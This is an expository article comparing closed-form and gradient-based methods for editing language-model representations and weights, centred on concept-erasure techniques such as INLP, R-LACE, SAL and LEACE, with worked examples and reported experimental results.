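# Editing Model Representations by Closed-Form Projection and by Gradient Descent

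## Two ways to compute an edit

A neural network turns each input into vectors of numbers at each layer before it produces an output. Editing a trained network means changing those vectors, or the weights that produce them, so that the network drops an attribute, gives a different answer to a factual question or writes in a different tone, without fully retraining it. Researchers compute such edits in two ways. A closed-form edit comes directly from a formula in linear algebra, such as a projection or a least-squares solution. For a gradient-based edit, the researcher defines a loss function, which measures how far the network is from the wanted behaviour, and lowers it by many small changes. The two methods produce the same edit on one class of problems, and much of the disagreement about them concerns how closely real edits resemble that class.

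### Representations and directions

A representation is the vector by which a network encodes an input at a given layer. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) writes it as f(x), where the function f maps a text x to a list of d numbers. In a transformer, the standard architecture for language models, every token (a word or piece of a word) has such a vector. Each layer adds to this vector the output of attention, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and the output of a feed-forward block, or MLP, which processes each token's vector separately.

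People can often interpret directions in a representation, but rarely its individual numbers. Work on word vectors in 2013 found that the vector for "king" minus the vector for "queen" roughly equals "man" minus "woman", so adding one fixed offset to the vector for a male word roughly gives the vector for its female counterpart. Lee, Canby and colleagues recount this work in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026). Under the linear representation hypothesis, which generalises the finding, networks encode concepts as directions in activation space. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) formalises the hypothesis as a sum, h = c₁ + … + cₙ, with one vector for each concept present in the input. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* uses f(x) = Az(x), where the columns of A are the directions and z(x) lists their strengths, nearly all of which are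 zero.

*How Many Features Can a Language Model Store Under the Linear Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) proves that a layer can hold exponentially many features relative to its neurons, even if later layers can read them only linearly. When there are more feature directions than dimensions, the directions cannot all be orthogonal, so deleting one also removes part of any others that overlap with it.

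*On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues, 2024) offers an explanation of why training produces directions. In its simple model of next-token prediction, the training objective and the built-in bias of gradient descent together favour linear encodings. Lee and colleagues point out that this argument covers only the last layer. Experiments, however, tend to find the clearest linear structure in the middle of the network, and nobody has yet explained the mismatch.

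The evidence for linear encoding is good for many concepts and poor for some. Sentiment, truthfulness, political leaning and the latitude of a place have roughly linear encodings in at least some models, but days of the week lie on a circle, and the numbers in two-digit addition lie on a spiral. The result can also depend on which concept is tested. In a network that learned from records of the board game Othello, linear classifiers told black discs from white with only 62 to 75 per cent accuracy, yet they told "my disc" from "your disc" with 99 per cent. Lee and colleagues conclude that not every feature is a direction, and that the weaker claim that some features are directions is almost impossible to refute. They want each claim tied to a particular model, layer, feature and dataset. This seems the right standard for editing, because success with gender in one model is weak evidence that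 a linear edit will work for another concept in a different model. A linear edit can still remove some curved encodings. A circle lies in a plane, so a map that deletes the whole plane deletes the circle, while a map that deletes a single line leaves part of it behind.

"The direction of a concept" is also ambiguous. It can mean the direction along which a probe (a classifier trained on representations to test for some piece of information) reads the concept, or the direction in which steering pushes a representation towards the concept. Yao, Li and Liu (2026) show in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* that the two are different mathematical objects. Multiplying the first coordinate of the space by ten multiplies the steering vector's first entry by ten but divides the probe's by ten. A good probe direction may not be a good direction to push along or to delete.

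### Keys and values

Many edits act on a weight matrix W, which multiplies an input vector to give an output vector. This multiplication can serve as a lookup, where the input is a key k and the output is its value v = Wk. For example, W = v₁k₁ᵀ + v₂k₂ᵀ stores two pairs whose keys are perpendicular and have length one. Multiplying W by k₁ returns exactly v₁, because k₁ᵀk₁ = 1 and k₂ᵀk₁ = 0. If the keys are not perpendicular, this sum also adds a multiple of v₂ to the output for k₁.

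*Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020) brought the idea to language models. A feed-forward block has two matrices with a nonlinear function between them, and the paper treats each hidden neuron as one memory cell, whose key responds to a pattern in the text and whose value makes the tokens that usually follow that pattern more likely. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022), which introduced the fact-editing method ROME, instead treats the block's second matrix as a single memory. The key is the whole vector entering that matrix, for instance at the last token of "Space Needle", and the value is the vector leaving it, which carries properties of the Space Needle such as its location in Seattle. We use "key" and "value" in this whole-vector sense because it suits formulas: storing facts means solving WK ≈ V, where the columns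 of K are the keys and the columns of V are the values.

### Editing activations and editing weights

An edit can change the activations while the model runs, or change the weights permanently. In *Why Steering Works*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) compare the two on one linear step, h′ = Wh + b. Steering adds a fixed vector v at a chosen strength m, giving Wh + b + mv. This amounts to a temporary change in the bias b, and it shifts the representation by the same amount for every input. A weight edit gives (W + ΔW)h + b, which shifts the representation by ΔWh. Because this shift depends on the input, a weight edit can have a large effect on one key and none on another.

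Some edits can be made either by changing the weights or by filtering outputs at run time. In *Model Editing as a Robust and Denoised Variant of DPO*, Uppaal, He and colleagues (2024) computed the differences between the representations of paired toxic and non-toxic sentences and extracted the main directions of difference. They then replaced a weight matrix W with (I − P)W, where I is the identity matrix and P keeps only the components along those directions. For any input h, ((I − P)W)h = (I − P)(Wh), so the new weights give the same result as filtering the old output on every run, without the extra operations. The edit filters only the output of W, so other parts of the network can still write along the same directions.

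Small edits to activations and small edits to weights are closely related. *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (Adila, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) compares small changes to the activations entering a feed-forward block with small changes to the block's weights. Their effects on the output match term by term, except for one contribution from the final matrix, which an adjustment after the block can supply. *First-Order Steering* (2026) uses a similar approximation to turn learned weight updates into steering vectors. The two kinds of edit are not fully equivalent, because a transformer layer adds the block's output F(x) to its input x. Editing the block's output weights changes F(x) and leaves x alone, while a linear edit after the sum must treat x + F(x) as one quantity. Adila and colleagues prove that combining both kinds of edit gives functions that neither can give alone.

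Researchers can derive a steering vector by averaging activations or train it by gradient descent. They have the same choice between a closed-form calculation and training when they edit the weights.

### Projection, least squares and the pseudoinverse

A projection is a linear map P that gives the same result whether it is applied once or twice: P² = P. It keeps part of a vector and sends certain directions to zero. For example, more than one projection can make the first coordinate of (3, 1) zero. The orthogonal projection gives (0, 1), the nearest point whose first coordinate is zero, at a distance of 3. The oblique projection that sends (a, b) to (0, b − a) gives (0, −2), which is about 4.2 away.

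An orthogonal projection always moves a single vector the least. Over a dataset, however, the constraint may concern averages and correlations instead of individual points, and an oblique projection can then satisfy it with less total movement. This is why the erasure method in *LEACE* (2023) is generally oblique.

Least squares is the standard way to solve equations that have no exact solution. It chooses the answer with the smallest sum of squared errors. Often many answers tie, and a common rule is to take the one whose squared entries have the smallest sum. For WK ≈ V, that answer is W = VK⁺, where K⁺ is the Moore–Penrose pseudoinverse of K, which exists for every matrix. For a single key k, the pseudoinverse is kᵀ/(kᵀk), the transposed key divided by its squared length.

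The pseudoinverse also gives two orthogonal projections: KK⁺ projects onto the span of the keys, and I − KK⁺ projects onto the directions orthogonal to them. An update of the form M(I − KK⁺), for any matrix M of the right size, leaves the output for every key in K unchanged, since (I − KK⁺)K = 0. Editors who want to protect old facts confine their updates to these orthogonal directions, the null space of the protected keys.

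### Where gradient descent ends up

Suppose an edit should make W return chosen values V for the keys K. The present shortfall is the residual, R = V − WK, and the task is to find an update ΔW that makes half the sum of squares of ΔWK − R as small as possible. Gradient descent starts at ΔW = 0 and repeats

ΔW ← ΔW + η(R − ΔWK)Kᵀ,

where η is the step size. Each row of ΔW is an ordinary linear regression, with the keys as data points and the residuals as responses, so the theory of regression applies directly.

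That theory fixes the destination. Every step adds a combination of the keys, so a search from zero never acquires a component at right angles to all of them. Among the updates that fit equally well, the one without such a component is the smallest. Gradient descent from zero therefore converges, for a small enough step, to RK⁺, the minimum-norm least-squares solution. Sonthalia, Lok and Rebrova (2024), in *On Regularization via Early Stopping for Least Squares Regression*, give the whole path as well as the endpoint. In the notation used here, with a constant step, the update after t steps is

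ΔWₜ = RK⁺(I − (I − ηKKᵀ)ᵗ).

The search is a formula too, and letting t grow without limit turns it into the pseudoinverse solution.

A small example shows that the two methods agree. Let W = [1, 0], let the key be k = (1, 1), and let the desired output be 3. The current output is 1, so the residual is 2. The squared length of the key is also 2, so the formula gives the update 2 × (1, 1)/2 = (1, 1). The new matrix is [2, 1], which outputs 3. Gradient descent on half the squared error, with step size 0.25, proceeds as follows.

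| Step | Update | Output for k | Remaining error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 0) | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | (0.5, 0.5) | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | (0.75, 0.75) | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | (0.875, 0.875) | 2.75 | 0.25 |
| limit | (1, 1) | 3 | 0 |

The error halves with each step. The update (2, 0) would also have produced an output of 3, but it is longer, and gradient descent from zero does not reach it. Starting from (1, 0) instead, gradient descent ends at (1.5, 0.5), because its steps do not change the part of the starting point that is at right angles to the key.

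Gradient descent converges quickly with one key, but with several its speed depends on the condition number, the ratio of the largest to the smallest non-zero eigenvalue of KKᵀ. Each eigenvalue s belongs to one direction in the space of keys, and each step multiplies the error along that direction by 1 − ηs. The largest eigenvalue limits the step size η, since too long a step overshoots and diverges, and the smallest non-zero eigenvalue then determines the speed. For the nearly identical keys (1, 0) and (1, 0.01), with desired changes in output of 0 and 1, the pseudoinverse gives the exact solution, the update (0, 100), without iteration. The condition number is about 40,000, and gradient descent with step size 0.5 needs nearly 28,000 steps to close half the distance to that solution.

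That solution may not be desirable, because an update of 100 on one weight, made to separate two keys that barely differ, will distort the output for any other key with a sizeable second coordinate. Stopping the search after 100 steps gives an update of about (0.5, 0.25), which changes the output by roughly 0.5 for both keys. This update is much smaller, but it doesn't separate the two keys.

Ridge regression reaches a similar compromise with a formula. It adds a penalty of λ times the squared size of the update, which makes the solution RKᵀ(KKᵀ + λI)⁻¹. With λ = 0.02, it gives almost the same outputs as the stopped search in the two-key case. This λ is one over the training time, which is 50 here (100 steps of 0.5). Ali, Kolter and Tibshirani (2018) studied this rule in *A Continuous-Time View of Early Stopping for Least Squares*. They proved that, under this rule, the risk of gradient descent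 with infinitely small steps is at most 1.69 times that of ridge, where risk is the expected squared error in the estimated weights.

Both methods shrink the solution most along directions in which the keys vary little. Along a direction where the keys have variance s, ridge regression keeps a fraction s/(s + λ) of the full solution, and gradient descent stopped at time t keeps 1 − e^(−ts). No single λ makes these fractions equal for every s. Sonthalia and colleagues obtain an exact match for gradient descent with finite steps by letting the ridge penalty differ from direction to direction, so an editor can reproduce the effect of early stopping with a closed-form formula.

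The closed-form solution requires a map that is linear in the edit, a loss that is quadratic in it, and targets that the editor knows beforehand. For gradient descent to reach the same smallest solution, it must also start from zero. Where these conditions hold, iterating does not improve the final edit, and the formula's advantages are speed and exactness. A language model as a whole meets none of the first three conditions, because a change in one layer passes through nonlinear functions in later layers, the usual loss is the negative logarithm of a token's probability, and nobody knows in advance which value vector will make the model answer "Paris". Editing formulas are therefore applied to a part of the network where the conditions do hold. Setting up this smaller problem may itself require a search. ROME, for example, finds its target value by gradient descent before a formula writes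 that value into the weights. If the smaller problem represents the full network poorly, the formula still solves it exactly, but the edit may not have the intended effect on the model's output.

### How researchers score an edit

Papers on factual edits often report three measures. Efficacy is the share of edits for which the model gives the new answer to the prompt that defined the edit. Generalisation is the same share for paraphrases of that prompt. Specificity is the share of unedited facts that the edit leaves unchanged. Some papers, including *SCAN* (2026), call these measures reliability, generality and locality.

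Papers can use the same name for different tests, so their percentages are comparable only if the tests match. On zsRE, a question-answering benchmark, *MetaKE* (2026) counts an edit as effective only if the new answer is the model's most probable one. On CounterFact, a set of 21,919 deliberately false facts, Meng and colleagues require only that the new answer be more probable than the old one, so a model can pass even if a third answer is more probable than both. *Moir* (2026) defines both kinds of score. Its stricter version checks each token of the answer under teacher forcing, where the evaluator supplies the correct earlier tokens, so even a full score does not guarantee that the model would produce the answer unaided.

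Specificity is the easiest to measure badly. The zsRE version that Meng and colleagues used tests unrelated facts drawn from a very large pool, where an edit is unlikely to do visible harm. GPT-2 XL scored 24.2 per cent on it before editing, and between 23.2 and 24.9 per cent after edits by seven different methods. CounterFact exposes the damage by testing neighbours, other subjects for which the old answer is true and should stay true. Plain fine-tuning of GPT-J reached 100 per cent efficacy and 96.6 per cent on paraphrases, but its neighbourhood score fell from 83.0 to 10.3 per cent. The ordinary average of these three results would still be 69. Meng and colleagues report the harmonic mean, which is 25.5, because one low value lowers it sharply.

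Concept erasure requires a different test because its goal is to remove information. Researchers train a probe on the edited representations and compare its accuracy with that of a constant guess. If 70 per cent of the examples have one label, always guessing that label is 70 per cent accurate, and after complete erasure the probe should do no better. Linear guardedness means that no linear classifier can beat the constant guess. Any information about the concept that a probe can still recover is called leakage. The network may not use the same information that a probe can extract, so careful studies also check whether the model's behaviour changes.

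Running general benchmarks before and after an edit can reveal wider harm. Common choices are MMLU for knowledge, GSM8K for mathematics and HellaSwag for common sense. The strength of an edit matters as much as its type. Xu and colleagues varied the strength of steering vectors and weight updates in two language models, and measured both how far the model moved towards the target concept and how well it could produce a coherent, relevant answer. For every kind of edit, the ability to produce such an answer was highest near zero strength and fell as the strength grew. Comparing two methods at one arbitrary strength can therefore favour whichever was applied more weakly.

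## The case for formulas: removing a concept from activations

Concept erasure, which removes an attribute such as gender from a model's representations, is the strongest case for closed-form editing. If only linear probes matter, a formula solves the problem exactly, because the edited vectors must satisfy a linear equation and the size of the edit is a sum of squares. Researchers took seven years to establish this. They first picked the direction to delete by hand, then found directions by training classifiers, and then searched for one by gradient descent. In 2023, *LEACE* proved that the edit can be computed from the averages and covariances of the data alone.

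### Finding the direction to delete

Work on removing concepts began with word embeddings, which give each word one fixed vector. In *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016) studied 300-dimensional vectors trained on Google News articles. Arithmetic on these vectors completed "man is to king as woman is to" with "queen", and "man is to computer programmer as woman is to" with "homemaker".

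To find a gender direction, they took ten pairs of words, such as "she" and "he" or "mother" and "father", and subtracted one word's vector from the other's in each pair. They then applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. One direction, g, accounted for most of the variation. They subtracted the component along g, (w·g)g, from the vector w of each word that ought to be neutral, such as "nurse", and rescaled the result to length one. Words with a gender in their definition, such as "sister", kept this component. They also adjusted pairs such as "grandmother" and "grandfather" to differ only along g, which puts "babysit" at the same distance from both.

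Crowd workers then judged 150 analogies generated from the vectors for "she" and "he". A majority of the ten judges saw a gender stereotype in 19 per cent of the analogies before the edit and in 6 per cent after it. The edit changed the completion of "he is to doctor as she is to" from "nurse" to "physician". Scores on three standard tests of word similarity and analogy changed by less than half a point.

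These tests did not show whether the vectors still contained gender information. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues checked this in *Null It Out* (2020), using another set of word embeddings, GloVe. They took the 7,500 words furthest towards "he" and the 7,500 furthest towards "she" on the line between those two words, then removed ten hand-picked gender directions from the vectors, of the kind Bolukbasi and colleagues had used. A linear classifier still told the two groups apart with 80.7 per cent accuracy, because many other directions carry weaker cues to the same distinction.

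Iterative nullspace projection (INLP) learns which directions to delete. It trains a linear classifier to predict the attribute and deletes the direction that the classifier uses. For a two-class attribute and a classifier with weight vector w, this replaces x with x − w(wᵀx)/(wᵀw). INLP repeats these steps on what remains until no new classifier beats a constant guess. On GloVe, linear accuracy fell from 100 per cent to 54.4 after ten rounds and 49.3 after 35, although a small neural network still reached 85.0. Profession words also remained largely grouped by their original bias, as the correlation between a profession's original bias and the bias of its hundred nearest neighbours fell only from 0.852 to 0.734.

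Ravfogel and colleagues also tested INLP on 393,423 short biographies, each labelled with a gender and one of 28 professions. A linear classifier predicted the profession from a vector that BERT, a language model, computed from the biography. For each profession, they measured the difference between the share of women and the share of men whose profession the classifier predicted correctly. The root mean square of these differences is the true-positive-rate gap, their measure of bias. With 300 gender classifiers, INLP cut the gap from 0.184 to 0.095, while profession accuracy fell from 80.9 to 75.2 per cent.

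That loss of accuracy is partly avoidable, because INLP can delete more than it needs to. Let z be a label that is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and let u and v be independent noise with mean zero and variance one. The two features are x₁ = z + u + v and x₂ = u. Their covariance matrix is [[3, 1], [1, 1]], and their covariances with the label are (1, 0). The best linear predictor of z is a multiple of x₁ − x₂, since the subtraction cancels u. If INLP uses least-squares regression as its classifier, it deletes the direction (1, −1), which leaves (x₁ + x₂)/2 in both coordinates. This average still contains z, so a second round deletes it too, leaving nothing. Deleting only the first coordinate would have removed the label and kept x₂.

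### An adversarial game, and two formulas

Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues proved in *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure* (2022) that INLP is not optimal for regression. They recast erasure as a game in which a predictor chooses weights to minimize its loss, and an eraser chooses an orthogonal projection, deleting k directions, to make that minimum loss as high as possible. For linear regression, they solved the game with a formula that deletes the direction Xᵀy, the covariance between the features and the target. INLP's first round instead deletes (XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀy, the weights of the best predictor.

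For logistic regression, they found no formula and used gradient descent instead. The set of projections is hard to search because the average of two projections is usually not a projection, so their method, R-LACE, searches a larger set that includes all such averages. It takes a gradient step to improve the classifier, then one to improve the eraser, then moves the eraser back into that larger set, and repeats.

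The search found much smaller edits than INLP. On GloVe, removing one direction lowered gender accuracy to almost 50 per cent, while INLP had not reached that level after removing 20. The result was similar on the biographies, with BERT vectors that Ravfogel and colleagues had first reduced to 300 dimensions.

| BERT vectors | Gender accuracy (%) | Profession accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 99.3 | 79.1 |
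| INLP, 1 direction removed | 99.0 | 79.1 |
| INLP, 100 directions removed | 53.2 | 71.9 |
| R-LACE, 1 direction removed | 52.5 | 78.9 |
| R-LACE, 100 directions removed | 52.8 | 77.3 |
| Constant guess | 53.5 | 30.0 |

They also trained BERT itself against an adversary that tried to predict gender. The adversary's accuracy fell close to chance during training, but a new linear classifier recovered gender from the finished model with more than 99 per cent accuracy. Adversarial training of the whole network therefore failed on this dataset, although a constrained search over projections had succeeded.

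*Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) places INLP and R-LACE in a broader family of gradient-based edits. If the only edits allowed are R-LACE's projections, the family's objective reduces to R-LACE's. INLP corresponds to a version that replaces each gradient step with a full deletion. The broader framework can handle several concepts and tasks at once, which R-LACE's original game does not cover.

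Two other groups published methods in 2022 that avoid the search. In *Gold Doesn't Always Glitter*, Shao, Ziser and Cohen (2022) proposed spectral attribute removal (SAL). SAL computes the covariance between each feature and each label, then uses a singular value decomposition of this cross-covariance matrix to rank directions by how strongly they vary with the labels. An orthogonal projection deletes the top ones. On GloVe, deleting one direction left the accuracy of predicting gender unchanged, and deleting two reduced it to 50.2 per cent. Two were probably needed because the calculation did not subtract the averages first, so the first direction mostly captured the overall mean.

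*Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) takes this approach further with Mean Projection, which subtracts one class's average vector from the other's and removes only the resulting direction. This method hid gender from linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds of INLP and changed fewer words' nearest neighbours. INLP did better on a test of associations between names and stereotyped topics, though most of its extra effects came after it had hidden gender from linear classifiers.

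### When a linear classifier can do no better than guess

SAL and Mean Projection worked, but nobody had proved that they must. A proof needed an exact condition for linear guardedness. *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* (2022) had formally defined a representation as guarding an attribute against a family of predictors if using the representation does not lower their best cross-entropy loss (the loss that logistic regression minimises). *LEACE* extends the definition to every convex loss and proves that a representation linearly guards an attribute exactly when all classes have the same mean vector.

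One half of the proof assumes that the class means are equal, so any linear predictor has the same average output in every class. By Jensen's inequality, replacing the outputs within a class by their average cannot increase the expected value of a convex loss. A constant predictor that always outputs this average therefore does at least as well as the linear predictor.

The other half starts from a constant predictor that is optimal under cross-entropy. The gradient of the loss must be zero there, because otherwise a small change in the weights would lower the loss. The gradient for class i is a non-zero multiple of the difference between the mean of class i and the mean of all the other examples, so each difference must be zero.

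Equal means are in turn the same thing as zero covariance. If Zⱼ is 1 for members of class j and 0 for everyone else, then

Cov(Xᵢ, Zⱼ) = P(Zⱼ = 1) × (E[Xᵢ | Zⱼ = 1] − E[Xᵢ]).

The left side is zero for every feature exactly when class j has the same mean as the whole dataset. An edit of the form Px + b turns the cross-covariance matrix C into PC, so it removes all linearly available information about the attribute if and only if PC = 0, meaning that P sends every column of C to zero. With k classes, C has at most k − 1 linearly independent columns, so a two-class attribute never requires deleting more than one direction.

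For two classes, projecting out the difference between the class means solves R-LACE's minimax game exactly. After this projection, no linear classifier can achieve a lower loss than a constant guess, which is the most any eraser can accomplish. R-LACE's gradient search therefore approximates a solution that can be computed directly by averaging the activations in each class and subtracting one mean from the other.

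The theorem is about loss, and a linear rule can still predict the class accurately when the means are equal. Suppose class A has the value −1 three times out of four and 3 otherwise, while class B has the value 1 three times out of four and −3 otherwise. Both means are zero, yet the rule "B if positive" is right 75 per cent of the time. Logistic regression would not find this rule, because its best weight is zero when the means are equal, but a search for the most accurate threshold would. The guarantee therefore covers probes trained in the usual way, with a logistic or hinge loss. It holds exactly only for the distribution that supplied the means, so if the means are estimated, fresh data will show small deviations.

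### The smallest edit

Many matrices satisfy PC = 0, including the one that turns every vector into zero. *LEACE* chooses the one with the smallest mean squared change. With μ for the average vector and Σ for the covariance matrix of the features, the formula is

r(x) = x − Σ^(1/2) Q Σ^(−1/2) (x − μ),

where Q is the orthogonal projection onto the columns of Σ^(−1/2)C. If Σ has no inverse, a pseudoinverse takes its place. Read from right to left, the formula subtracts the mean and "whitens" the data, which means rescaling it so that the features are uncorrelated and all have variance one. It then picks out the part that covaries with the labels, undoes the whitening and subtracts this part from the original vector.

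Considering each output coordinate separately shows why the data is whitened. The first coordinate of the edited vector must be a linear combination of features that is uncorrelated with the label. Finding the combination closest on average to the original coordinate, x₁, is a regression problem. In whitened data, "uncorrelated" and "perpendicular" mean the same thing, so an orthogonal projection solves the regression. Because each coordinate has its own best answer, the same edit is optimal however changes in different coordinates are weighted, and also under every other distance that comes from an inner product.

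In the example above, the covariance of a₁x₁ + a₂x₂ with z is a₁, so only multiples of x₂ are uncorrelated with z. The multiple of x₂ closest to x₁ is x₂ itself, since the covariance of the two features and the variance of x₂ are both 1. The second coordinate needs no change. LEACE thus sends (x₁, x₂) to (x₂, x₂), with a mean squared change of E[(x₁ − x₂)²] = 3 + 1 − 2 = 2. Orthogonal projection sends the point to (0, x₂), with a mean squared change of E[x₁²] = 3. Both edits remove z, but LEACE keeps the shared noise u in the first coordinate.

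The matrix that does this, [[0, 1], [0, 1]], is an oblique projection because it moves points parallel to the first axis onto the line x₁ = x₂, which is not perpendicular to that axis. Guardedness determines only which directions P deletes, so the editor can still choose where the points land, whereas an orthogonal projection fixes where they land.

For two classes the formula simplifies to

r(x) = x − c · bᵀ(x − μ)/(bᵀc), with b = Σ⁻¹c,

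where c is the vector of covariances between features and label. It points along the difference between the class means, while b is the direction of the best least-squares probe. LEACE thus uses a different direction for each of the two jobs that Yao and colleagues distinguish: it measures the concept along b and removes it along c. INLP with least-squares classifiers uses b for both, and SAL and Mean Projection use c for both.

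| Edit in the example | Result | Mean squared change | Can a linear probe find z? |
|---|---|---|---|
| INLP, one round | ((x₁ + x₂)/2, (x₁ + x₂)/2) | 1 | Yes |
| INLP, two rounds | (0, 0) | 4 | No |
| SAL or Mean Projection | (0, x₂) | 3 | No |
| LEACE | (x₂, x₂) | 2 | No |
| Oracle LEACE | (x₁ − z, x₂) | 1 | No |

The last row shows a variant that needs the label of every vector being edited. It regresses the features on the label and subtracts the predicted part. Ordinary LEACE needs labels only for fitting, so it also works on new, unlabeled data.

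If the features are uncorrelated with equal variances, b and c point the same way and LEACE becomes an orthogonal projection. *MidSteer* (2026) uses this fact to connect erasure with steering, proving that deleting the component along a steering vector is the same as LEACE when the data have mean zero and an identity covariance matrix. Real activations rarely have such a covariance matrix, so deleting a mean-difference direction without whitening generally changes the representation more than necessary.

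The smaller change does not always matter. *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (Holsteg, Ravfogel and Wouters, 2025) proved that projections which delete the same directions lead to identical predictions if a linear classifier is then retrained without regularisation, because the classifier compensates for where each projection put the points. LEACE therefore has an advantage over SAL only when the rest of the network stays frozen or the new classifier has a penalty on its weights.

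### Tests on BERT, LLaMA and Pythia

*LEACE* repeats the biography experiment with vectors from the last layer of a frozen BERT. LEACE was the only method to reduce the accuracy of a logistic regression probe for gender to chance with a small edit, though R-LACE came close. A profession classifier trained on the original vectors scored 79.3 per cent before the edit and 77.3 per cent after it. The true-positive-rate gap fell from 0.198 to 0.084. The correlation between the gap in a profession and the share of women in that profession fell from 0.867 to 0.392.

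Refitting the profession classifier on the edited vectors raised accuracy to 78.1 per cent but brought the gap back up to 0.158. This is probably because LEACE equalises the averages for men and women over the whole dataset, while the gap compares men and women within one profession. Male and female nurses can still have different average vectors, and a refitted classifier can use the difference. Ravfogel and colleagues had anticipated this problem when they developed INLP, and in each round they trained the gender classifier on biographies from a single, randomly chosen profession. Anyone who uses LEACE for fairness also has to decide whether to equalise the averages overall or within each group, such as a profession.

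Erasure can also show how much a model relies on a property. In amnesic probing, researchers delete the property from the model's activations and measure how much performance drops. *LEACE* runs this test on part of speech, using 18 tags such as noun and verb. It edits one layer of BERT at a time and measures how well the model fills in missing words. Twenty rounds of INLP removed 360 of the 768 dimensions, yet a probe could still predict the tags better than a constant guess. LEACE removed only 17 dimensions, one fewer than the number of tags, and a linear probe could then do no better than a constant guess.

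In BERT, INLP did the most damage at layer 6, while LEACE did only mild damage up to layer 8 and the most at layer 11. The LEACE result suggests that the model depends on the removed information mainly near its output. INLP's result is hard to interpret because INLP removed nearly half the dimensions, which would harm a model whatever those dimensions encoded.

If only one layer is edited, the model can still use the concept at other layers. *LEACE* introduces concept scrubbing, which erases the concept at every layer. An edit at one layer changes the inputs to all later ones, so erasers fitted separately on the unedited model would no longer match the data. The procedure therefore fits an eraser at the first layer, applies it, runs the edited activations through to the next layer, and fits the next eraser on the resulting activations.

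The experiment scrubbed part of speech from seven language models in the LLaMA and Pythia families. It used about four million tokens to fit the erasers and about four million more to measure the effect. The table gives the loss in bits per byte, where lower is better. In the random condition, the edit removed the same number of randomly chosen directions. The last column is the loss of a predictor that uses only token frequencies.

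| Model | Unedited | Random | LEACE | SAL | Token frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.73 | 3.24 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA 13B | 0.66 | 0.66 | 1.84 | 3.26 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA 30B | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.96 | 3.16 | 2.90 |
| Pythia 160M | 0.90 | 0.99 | 2.79 | 3.53 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.70 | 0.72 | 2.25 | 3.44 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 0.64 | 0.66 | 3.57 | 4.17 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 12B | 0.62 | 0.63 | 3.20 | 4.69 | 2.66 |

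At any given layer, SAL and LEACE both hide part of speech completely from linear probes, but SAL raised the loss of LLaMA 7B by 2.55 bits and LEACE raised it by 1.04. More than half of the increase under SAL was therefore avoidable, and a researcher with only SAL would have greatly overestimated how much the model depends on part of speech.

The same reasoning casts some doubt on the LEACE figures. *LEACE* takes them as strong evidence that language models rely on linearly encoded part of speech, and the random condition does show that the number of deleted directions did not cause the increase in loss. But random directions in a space of thousands of dimensions usually carry little of the variation, while directions that separate nouns from verbs probably carry much more. In three of the four Pythia models, LEACE also raised the loss above that of predicting from token frequencies alone.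 A model that had lost only its knowledge of part of speech should still be able to use those frequencies, so some of the increase must come from other damage. LEACE makes the smallest edit to each layer's activations, but this does not guarantee the smallest change to the output after dozens of layers.

An oblique projection can also lengthen a vector, which an orthogonal projection never does. The edit in the example sends (0, 1) to (1, 1). In early scrubbing runs with LEACE, the activations at certain layers of some models grew until the calculation failed. The remedy was to blend the LEACE matrix with SAL's whenever the total variance would otherwise increase. Both matrices satisfy PC = 0, so any blend of them does too, and the guarantee still holds.

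### LEACE in recent research

By 2025 and 2026, LEACE had become a standard tool in studies with different aims. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) uses it as the main method for erasing sensitive attributes from embeddings shared by several applications. *MANCE* (2026) uses it as the first step in a procedure whose later steps target nonlinear traces of the concept.

Holsteg and colleagues tested LEACE on gender stereotypes in Llama models. They gave each profession word one score for how stereotypically male it is and another for how male it is by definition, so that "plumber" is high on the first and "waiter" on the second. They then measured how much one extra point on each score multiplied the odds of "he" over "she" as the next word, where 1 would mean no dependence. In Llama 2 7B, the multiplier for stereotype was 3.59 before editing and 0.85 after LEACE at the last layer. The multiplier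 for factual gender was 15.71 before editing, 12.14 after LEACE and 5.90 after SAL. Because the models were not retrained after editing, LEACE's smaller change to the activations preserved more of the dependence on factual gender. In Llama 3 8B, however, LEACE also cut the factual multiplier sharply, from 19.02 to 7.68. Their own variant of the formula aims to reduce this side effect.

Other researchers use erasure to explain predictions. *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026) uses LEACE as one of three erasers to search for the concepts behind a vision model's behaviour. *LIBERTy* (2026), a benchmark for explanations of language models, estimates a concept's effect by comparing the model's predictions before and after LEACE. It uses LEACE only for a disease-detection task, where a symptom can be absent, and not for attributes such as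 gender and occupation, where a person has one value or another. The theorem behind LEACE does not require an "absent" value. But LEACE gives all classes the same mean, so for gender the comparison would measure how a prediction changes when linear information about gender is missing, not how it would change if the same person had a different gender.

A formula can also remove a numerical attribute, provided that the probe is a least-squares regression. *A Mechanistic Interpretability Study of an Astronomy Foundation Model* (2026) erased a measure of an object's spatial extent after the first block of the network. On held-out data, a refitted probe explained 90.3 per cent of the variance in this measure before the edit and essentially none after it. One attention sub-layer later, the measure was again nearly as readable as without the edit, because the remaining activations contained enough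 information for the network to recompute it. The edit also affected redshift, the stretching of light that astronomers use to estimate distance. The share of variance in redshift that a probe could explain fell by 0.105 at the point of the edit and was still 0.054 lower after the encoder, against 0.011 for a control.

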